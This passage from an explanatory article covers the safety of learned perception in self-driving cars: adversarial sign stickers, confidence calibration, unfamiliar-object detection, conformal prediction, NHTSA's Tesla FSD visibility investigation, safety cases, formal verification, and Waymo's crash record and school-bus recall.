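Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation lies outside the network. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed its location, even when the researchers had removed the sign a minute earlier. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work throughout the approach. If an attack has an 80 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each second, and the sign is in view for five seconds, the probability that it stays hidden is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, assuming the seconds are independent.

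They applied this reasoning to measurements at several distances, using networks that the attacker knew in full. RP2's average success rate fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent, and SIB's fell from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent. These estimates may be too low, because the same sticker in the same light probably succeeds or fails for several seconds at a time, just as a detector's misses tend to come in runs.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the only car that the attacks fooled does remember signs, and the only car without this memory was never fooled. Another likely reason is that the researchers couldn't access the cars' networks, so they had to design the stickers on public ones. Nakkiran showed that quirks of a single network don't carry over to others, and patterns in the data carry over only if the other network has learned them too. A manufacturer's training pictures, camera and network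 design may all differ from those used for the public networks, but the companies don't publish them, so outsiders can't check.

Anyone can also hide a stop sign without an adversarial example, by covering it or knocking it down. In the cars tested, sign recognition puts a symbol on a display, and the driver can still see the real sign. For now, stickers that hide signs are a small danger compared with the ordinary misses and tracking errors described earlier.

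Fake signs could be a bigger problem than hidden ones. A car that remembers signs needs to be fooled only once on the approach, so an attack that works 20 per cent of the time in each of five seconds has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67 probability of success. Wang and colleagues estimate that the fake signs from SIB would succeed 64.2 per cent of the time on networks the attacker doesn't know, compared with 12.4 per cent for its hidden signs. They didn't try fake signs on the four cars. If a driverless car obeyed one on a fast road, it could brake hard when the drivers behind have no reason to expect it.

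## Confidence, and knowing when the camera cannot see

A network can be confident and wrong even when nobody is attacking it. The braking rule uses softmax values as probabilities, but the softmax calculation does not include how often the network is right.

Training helps explain why confidence and accuracy can differ. Suppose a network gives a training picture scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes, and the picture's label is the first class. The softmax value for that class is 0.665 and the loss is 0.41. Doubling all the scores raises the value to 0.867 and lowers the loss to 0.14, although the network still gives the same answer. Once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can easily keep lowering the loss by making the scores larger. The network makes more mistakes on new pictures, but its scores are often just as large.

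### Expected calibration error

A network is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort the test pictures into bins by the network's confidence in its top answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of pictures in each bin:

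ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of pictures in bin b and n is the total. With 100 pictures and two bins, the result might be:

| Confidence | Pictures | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 or more | 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

ECE = 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11

This network is overconfident by 11 percentage points on average.

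Gaps between confidence and accuracy can cancel out within a bin. For example, a network might always be 90 per cent confident, but be right on every daytime picture and on only 80 per cent of an equal number of night pictures. Its ECE would be zero, even though it is overconfident at night.

The ECE also covers only the top answer. In the braking example, the top answer was "plastic bag", but the decision depended on the 5 per cent probability given to "pedestrian". The car should brake at any probability above about 0.1 per cent. Such small values are hard to check because, among 10,000 shapes that each had a correctly stated 0.1 per cent chance of being a pedestrian, only about ten would be pedestrians.

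### Temperature scaling

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes as arguably the most common calibration method. It divides every score by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p = softmax(z / T)

With a temperature of T = 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0. The softmax values change from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.506, 0.307, 0.186). A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

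After training, engineers freeze the network's weights and choose the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a validation set.

The car's action may change even though the top answer stays the same. Suppose there are only two classes, and "plastic bag" scores 7.6 points higher than "pedestrian". The probability of a pedestrian is then 0.05 per cent, so the car drives on. Dividing the scores by T = 2 reduces the lead to 3.8 points and raises the probability to 2.2 per cent, so the car brakes.

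### Older and newer networks

Guo and colleagues made the problem widely known with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 tended to be overconfident, and that other kinds of network, including recurrent ones, were also poorly calibrated. To their surprise, temperature scaling worked better than more general methods that adjust the classes separately.

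Newer networks are often underconfident, meaning that they are right more often than their confidence scores suggest. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks with three older ones on ImageNet, and found that the newer ones were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt was right for 86.2 per cent of pictures and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right for 81.8 per cent and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the transformer.

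One likely reason is label smoothing, a training method that sets the target for the right class at about 0.9 instead of 1. The loss is then lowest when the network is about 90 per cent confident, even if it is always right.

Underconfidence is often safer than overconfidence. If a car brakes whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.1 per cent, it will brake for a pedestrian whether the network assigns that label 60 or 90 per cent. But an underconfident network also assigns too much probability to "pedestrian" when the object is a bag, so the car brakes needlessly more often.

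In 2021, Minderer and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the best networks of the time were more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors, and that their calibration held up better under distribution shift. Hekler and colleagues found that the first trend had reversed. Under shift, however, the newer networks' calibration improved. On ImageNetV2, the ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

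This improvement comes partly from two errors cancelling out. Distribution shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which brings an underconfident network's confidence closer to its accuracy. If the underconfidence has already been corrected, the same shift tends to make the network overconfident. Suppose a network is 78 per cent confident and 87 per cent accurate on clear pictures, but 62 per cent confident and 60 per cent accurate in fog. A temperature that raises its confidence to 87 per cent on clear pictures might raise it to 73 per cent in fog, widening the gap there from 2 points to 13.

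Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the expected calibration error of EVA, one of the newer networks, by 0.018 and 0.034 on ImageNet-C pictures at the two highest levels of damage. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) points out that temperature scaling cannot adjust to shifted data. A manufacturer that calibrates a network on clear days can therefore make the network's confidence less reliable in bad weather.

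Results on ImageNet may also not apply in a hospital. Hekler and colleagues tested CNNs and transformers on four medical datasets (X-rays, ultrasound, skin photographs and retinal scans), and the CNNs were better calibrated on all four.

### High confidence in unfamiliar objects

Calibration is about how often a network chooses the right class from its list. If the object belongs to none of the classes, every answer is wrong, but the softmax values still add up to one.

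Suppose a network has two classes, "vehicle" and "animal", and its last layer uses two features. One measures wheel-like patterns and gives the vehicle score, and the other measures fur-like patterns and gives the animal score. A typical car has feature values of (4, 1), so the vehicle score leads by 3 and the network is 95 per cent confident in "vehicle". A pile of tyres on the road has far more wheel-like patterns than any car, with values of (9, 1), so the vehicle score leads by 8 and the network is 99.97 per cent confident in "vehicle".

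The confidence is higher for the tyres than for a real car because the softmax value depends on which side of the class boundary an input is on and how far it is from that boundary. It doesn't depend on whether the training set contained anything similar.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The simplest detection method flags any input whose maximum softmax value is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it would flag an object with features of (2.5, 2.5), because the network is only 50 per cent confident, but it would miss the tyres.

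Another method measures distance in feature space. A program records the average features of each class in the training set and flags inputs that are far from every average. If the average car is at (4, 1) and the average animal is at (1, 4), the tyres are 5 units from the car and about 8.5 from the animal, so a limit of 3 units would flag them.

Real features vary by different amounts, so a common version divides each difference by the feature's usual spread. For features that vary independently, the distance from a class average is

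d = √( Σ ((f_i − μ_i) / σ_i)² )

where f_i is the input's value for feature i, μ_i is the class average and σ_i is the standard deviation. If cars have a spread of 2 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second, an object at (6, 1) is at a distance of 1 and an object at (4, 3) is at a distance of 4. Both are 2 units from the average car before the correction.

Distance fails to identify an unfamiliar object when its features are familiar. A life-size picture of a car on the back of a lorry might be at exactly (4, 1). Training keeps features that separate the known classes, and it may discard the details that would distinguish a new object from them.

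Results therefore vary widely between methods, as they did on the RoadAnomaly benchmark, which tests unfamiliar objects. Glare and fog are a different problem, because the object may be an ordinary car that the camera can barely see.

False alarms are a serious problem when bad frames are rare. Suppose glare blinds a camera for 108 of the 108,000 frames it takes in an hour. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of bad frames and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones will raise about 103 correct alarms and 1,079 false ones. Requiring 30 flagged frames in a row would remove many of the false alarms, but it would also delay every real warning by a second, during which a car at 67 mph travels 30 metres.

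### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of classes that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. It works with any network, even a badly calibrated one:

1. Take 99 labelled pictures that the network did not train on.
2. For each, calculate 1 minus the softmax value of the right class. A high result means that the network did badly.
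3. Sort the results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
4. For a new picture, keep every class whose softmax value is at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

If the new picture has values of 0.665 for "plastic bag", 0.245 for "pedestrian" and 0.090 for "cyclist", the set contains "plastic bag" and "pedestrian". A car could then brake whenever "pedestrian" is in the set.

The guarantee holds because, if the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, its result is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right class. With n pictures and a permitted error rate α, the program takes the result with rank (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

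This argument assumes that the pictures are exchangeable, meaning that all orders of the 100 pictures are equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the 99 pictures come from clear days and the new one from fog, the new result will probably rank near the top. If the right class has a softmax value below 0.20 in 40 per cent of foggy pictures, the sets for those pictures will contain the right class only 60 per cent of the time, and the car will have no sign that the guarantee has failed. An unfamiliar object can also produce a small set. For example, the set for the tyres would contain only "vehicle".

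Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across all pictures. If 5 per cent of the pictures show pedestrians, the sets could leave out "pedestrian" for all of those pictures and still be right 95 per cent of the time. Engineers can calculate a separate threshold for pedestrians, but to promise at most one omission in 1,000, they need at least 999 labelled pedestrians from the conditions in which the car will drive.

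### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-only driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor. The US regulator NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

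On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and assesses whether FSD detects poor visibility and alerts the driver with enough time to respond. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one, and was examining six more incidents that might be related, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). An engineering analysis is required before NHTSA can seek a recall, as Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters. The comma investigation hasn't reached this stage. The agency typically completes such an analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. On that schedule, the FSD analysis would finish by September 2027.

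### Three separate failures

Three different things can go wrong when visibility is poor:

| Failure | What NHTSA reported | What it later asked Tesla for |
|---|---|---|
| The software doesn't detect an object | FSD lost track of a lead vehicle or never detected it | Maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare |
| The software doesn't recognise that its view is poor | The system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras | The conditions it can't recognise, and how often its monitors are right and wrong |
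| The warning comes too late | Some alerts came only immediately before the crash | The time from the first sign of poor visibility to recognition, and from detection to the alert |

Better calibration can't fix a missed detection, because if a detector produces no box for the car ahead, there is no confidence value to correct. An empty road and a road with a car hidden in fog can both produce an empty list of detections, so a monitor has to check image quality as well as the detector's output.

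A warning can also come too late even when the software has recognised the problem. Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stopped car. The Tesla covers 60 metres if the driver takes two seconds to react, and another 64 while braking at 7 metres per second squared. The alert must therefore come at least 124 metres before the stopped car, or about four seconds away at that speed. If fog hides the stopped car until it is 40 metres away, the system must warn the driver about the fog itself.

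NHTSA's wording doesn't show which of the three failures occurred in which of the nine crashes. The agency wrote that the system did not detect the conditions "and/or" did not provide alerts in time. Its statement about lead vehicles follows a sentence about additional crashes identified in Tesla's responses, so the statement may not apply to all nine.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is weaker than saying it would have prevented them, since the driver would still have had to react. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

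We also can't tell from nine crashes how often the system fails. The total may be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly. To calculate a rate, we would also need to know how far cars drove with FSD in glare, fog and dust, and how often the system warned drivers in time.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

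On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency asked for the monthly mileage driven with FSD, but not how much of it was in poor visibility.

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any tests of whether drivers still noticed the alert. It also asked for details of changes that reduced false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, including any increase in missed detections. For two of Tesla's visibility monitors, it asked how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or dust.

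Other requests cover what Tesla knew and what it told the public. One concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. NHTSA also requested evidence about "direct photon counting", a way of processing camera data that Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates the effect of glare. It also asked whether public statements such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" are accurate.

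Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September at the company's request (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight include the details of each crash, the full list of driver alerts and the "Radar Saves Us" material. The August deadline still applied to the questions about which conditions the system can't recognise, how long it takes to warn the driver and why Tesla removed the chime.

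## What it takes to show that a perception system is safe

A manufacturer has to argue that harmful failures are rare enough before it can put a driverless car on the road. Even perfect test accuracy is weak support for that argument. Suppose a detector makes no mistakes on 50,000 test pictures. By the rule explained below, its true error rate could still be as high as 6 in 100,000. At that rate, a camera that takes 108,000 frames an hour would produce six or seven errors an hour.

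This calculation assumes that the test pictures are a random sample of what the car will meet, which they rarely are. Most errors in single frames are harmless because the tracker bridges them, and a crash can happen even when the system detects every object. Accuracy on pictures therefore doesn't measure how often the car will crash.

### Miles without a death

The obvious alternative is to count deaths per mile. If a car has a probability p of a fatal failure in each mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

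(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. This is 3 divided by the death rate per mile, where 3 is rounded from −ln 0.05 = 2.996. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

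Any deaths on the way raise the requirement:

| Fatal failures so far | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to match 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 / n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 / n | 578 million |

Measuring the rate precisely takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20 per cent would require data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several such estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. This criticism doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula above.

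Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be informative. It also takes little driving to expose a bad system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed only 6 of 14 required driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

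### What an update does to the evidence

These calculations assume that the car stays the same. Suppose a new software release drives 20 million miles without a death before the next release replaces it. Its own record shows only that its death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, a limit nearly 14 times the human rate.

The miles driven with earlier releases still provide some evidence about the new release's safety, because most of the software is usually unchanged. The strength of that evidence depends on what the update could have affected. This is hard to judge if the update included a retrained neural network, because of the underspecification described earlier.

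### Two sensors with a shared weakness

Engineers often try to reach very low failure rates by combining sensors. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 object in 1,000, and their misses are independent, they both miss the same object only once in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 1 object in 1,000 is behind heavy spray, where each sensor misses half of the objects. Each sensor still misses 1 in 1,000 overall, so outside the spray it misses only about 1 in 2,000. The rate at which both miss the same object is

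- in spray: 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00025
- elsewhere: 0.999 × 0.0005 × 0.0005 = 0.00000025

Both sensors miss the same object about once in 4,000 objects, which is 250 times the one-in-a-million rate for independent sensors. Testing each sensor separately would give the same results whether or not their misses were independent. Engineers therefore have to test the sensors on the same objects, and would need about 3 million objects without a joint miss to support a claim of one in a million.

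The shared weakness can also be in the software that processes data from all the sensors, as it was in the tracker of Uber's car in Tempe.

### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the company's reliance on cameras in August 2025. He argued that radar and lidar make a car less safe because the software has to choose which sensor to use when their readings conflict.

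Simple rules handle disagreement between sensors badly. Suppose two independent sensors each miss 1 object in 1,000 and raise 10 false alarms per 1,000 miles. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an object misses one object in a million, but it has about 20 false alarms per 1,000 miles. A car that brakes only when both do has almost no false alarms, but it misses about 2 objects in 1,000.

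But the software doesn't have to choose one sensor. Suppose the camera gives a dark shape a 5 per cent probability of being a pedestrian, and the only alternative is a shadow. Lidar detects an upright surface for 99 per cent of pedestrians and 1 per cent of shadows. If it detects one here, the odds of a pedestrian become

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.99 / 0.01) = 5.2

This is a probability of 84 per cent. If lidar detects nothing, the probability drops to 0.05 per cent. That is below the threshold of about 0.1 per cent in the braking example, so the car drives on instead of stopping needlessly. However, the calculation needs accurate error rates for both sensors, including in fog and spray, where their errors may be linked.

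*BEVFusion* (2022), by Zhijian Liu, Haotian Tang and colleagues, provides some measurements. They compared 3D detectors on the nuScenes driving scenes, using mean average precision out of 100:

| Sensors | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 33.7 | 13.5 |
| Lidar | 62.8 | 35.4 |
| Cameras and lidar | 68.5 | 42.8 |

The combined detector did better than lidar alone both by day and at night, which suggests that combining the sensors helped more than conflicts between them hurt. Camera detectors have improved a great deal since the test, so the measured size of the camera's disadvantage is out of date. The test also requires positions in three dimensions, which favours lidar because it measures distance directly. Lidar supplies its own light, so its lower score at night suggests that the night scenes are also harder for reasons other than darkness.

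Better detection scores don't prove that a car with lidar will crash less. Waymo's driverless taxis use cameras, lidar and radar, but they also differ from Teslas in their maps, their software and where they drive, so comparing the two companies' crashes can't isolate the effect of the sensors. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla (EA26002) hasn't settled whether lidar would reduce crashes either.

### What the standards require

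ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers cars that become dangerous when nothing has broken, for instance because glare blinds a camera. It requires the manufacturer to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from 2024, adds guidance and requirements for AI components and the data used to build them.

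| Subject | What the manufacturer has to show | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data cover the intended use, the labels are good enough and the test data are separate | How many pictures of children at night are enough |
| Operating conditions | The car is acceptably safe on the roads and in the weather it is meant for | How thick fog has to be before the car must stop |
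| Monitoring | The company finds and corrects failures after release | How many incidents justify a restriction or a recall |

Neither document sets a maximum number of deaths per mile or a minimum accuracy for a detector, so the manufacturer has to choose and defend its own limits.

It can do so in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case can break a rate that is too low to measure into parts that engineers can test. Suppose a company wants missed pedestrians to cause at most one death in 2 billion miles. Demonstrating this by driving alone would take 6 billion miles without such a death. The company might instead argue that

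- a pedestrian steps into the car's path once every 10,000 miles
- the car fails to detect the pedestrian in time in 1 of 10,000 such encounters
- 1 in 20 of the resulting collisions is fatal

Multiplying these gives one death in 2 billion miles. Engineers could support the second figure with 30,000 simulated or staged encounters without a failure, but only if those encounters resemble real ones. The multiplication is also wrong if the figures are linked, for example if pedestrians step out more often on dark, fast roads, where detection is worse and collisions are deadlier. A safety case states such assumptions so that others can challenge them, but even a well-organised one can rest on a wrong assumption.

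Monitoring can lead a company to narrow the conditions in which its system operates. In 2026 Waymo restricted freeway driving after problems around construction zones, according to a recall report from NHTSA (2026). The company began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a defined range. The edge filter can illustrate this. Take the picture with dark pixels at 0 and bright ones at 1, the filter with −1, 0, 1 in each row, and the three class scores from the training example. Let every pixel change by up to 0.1. The filter has six weights of size 1, so each output can change by at most 0.6:

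- outputs on the edge: between 2.4 and 3.6
- outputs elsewhere, after the ReLU: between 0 and 0.6
- average of the feature map: between 1.2 and 2.1
- score for the first class (0.5 plus the average): between 1.7 and 2.6
- score for the second class (2.5 minus the average): between 0.4 and 1.3
- score for the third class: 0

The first class always has the highest score, so no change of this size can alter the answer. The proof covers infinitely many pictures, which no amount of testing could do. If pixels may change by 0.2, the proof fails because the answer can change. A picture with dark pixels at 0.2 and bright ones at 0.8 gives the first class a score of 1.4 and the second 1.6.

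In deeper networks, these ranges usually widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to prove anything. An exact proof has to consider whether each ReLU is on or off, and 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10^90 combinations. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, describes a program that avoids checking most of these combinations. The program proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. In comparison, one layer of 64 filters on a 224 × 224 image has about 3.2 million ReLU outputs.

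Later programs can prove results about image networks with millions of weights, but typically only for tiny changes to particular pictures. SortNet, a 2022 network designed to make such proofs easier, gave provably correct answers for about 40 per cent of CIFAR-10's test pictures when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255. The best network in the earlier RobustBench table withstood that leaderboard's attacks on 75 per cent of pictures, but without proof that other attacks would fail.

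Proofs about aircraft networks are also easier to interpret, because distance and speed are inputs to the network. Nobody has a formula for all the pictures that contain a pedestrian, so verification can't prove that a network will recognise every pedestrian. It can prove that the network's answer stays the same when a labelled picture changes slightly.

### Waymo's crash record

The strongest evidence that a car with learned perception can be safe comes from driving on public roads. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in the five areas that its public safety data covers. The table gives crashes per million miles.

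| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95 |

The reductions imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, when 93 were expected.

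Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, and cover only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77 and the reduction about 74 per cent, so the correction doesn't explain the result.

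The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but this doesn't show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. That figure applies only if there are no deaths, and it is based on a national rate that includes freeways. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. The record also combines results from many software releases and more than one city. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over Waymo's 8.6 million miles. A car no safer than they are would have none about 15 per cent of the time, so the 100 per cent reduction reported there is weak evidence.

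### How well the comparison holds up

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison with human drivers using about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, nearly the same as Waymo's own figure, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. But the reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small.

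The researchers had to decide which minor crashes a reasonable person would have reported, so the 68 per cent figure depends partly on judgment. Counting injuries and airbag deployments requires less judgment. The count of serious injuries may be incomplete, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Only about three serious crashes are confirmed, so three more would cut the reduction from 95 to 90 per cent.

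Empty cars also improve Waymo's injury figures, since a taxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the more severe driverless crashes of several companies. Someone was injured in 28.1 per cent of them, compared with 65.6 per cent of comparable human crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 43.8 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. That figure applies to the share of crashes that injure someone, not to Waymo's lower overall injury rate. Airbags in Waymo's cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries.

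Some of the remaining crashes were probably beyond the car's control. Waymo's smallest reduction in injury crashes, 48 per cent, was for rear-end crashes. Jang found that driverless cars ran into another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into them. This suggests that driverless cars detect vehicles ahead well, unless the way they brake makes others hit them more often. Jang found no sign of that in how the cars were moving at impact, but couldn't rule it out.

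The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it measures the benefit of replacing average driving. A comparison with attentive drivers would probably be less favourable. Waymo's adjustment also doesn't account for the time of day, and its cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) also reports the criticism that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that crashes per mile can be compared only when the roads and conditions match. These objections limit where the result applies, but none seems large enough to explain an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes on city streets.

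The result can't be extended to other companies, because they don't publish their driverless mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes the lack of a common standard for comparing safety claims. Even for Waymo, the record measures the whole service, including its route planning, maps and remote staff. It shows that perception is good enough for the service to have few injury crashes, but not how often the system misses pedestrians or other objects.

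### School buses

A self-driving system can have a low crash rate and still repeatedly do something dangerous. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By 24 November the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to or from school, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to the company.

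In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. It attributed the fault to a change in how the software predicted what other road users would do, not to detection (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed the predictions, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour in earlier releases, so the miles driven with them did not reveal the problem.

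Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault but reported no collisions, so the incidents added nothing to the injury and airbag-deployment figures in its safety data. To find a fault like this, a company has to count traffic violations as well as crashes.

### Whether the fix worked

On 12 January 2026, after the fix, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin that was picking up children. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

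A remote worker gave the wrong answer, but perception may have contributed. The car stopped, but its software requested help identifying the bus or its signals. The NTSB hasn't determined a probable cause. Remote staff are a form of redundancy, but here the car acted on the worker's answer even though the stop arms were in view.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, in November 2026. It covers 2,895 vehicles and will assess whether the recall fixed the problem and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

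The incidents after Waymo's software fix are strong evidence that its cars kept passing stopped school buses, but they don't show that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the fix is much longer. If there had been 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next eight months of school, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to about 2. The real numbers aren't public. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, reports that NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential. It also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March, but citations could miss some incidents because someone has to record the violation and issue a ticket. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how often Waymo's cars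 met stopped school buses before and after it, and how often they drove past.
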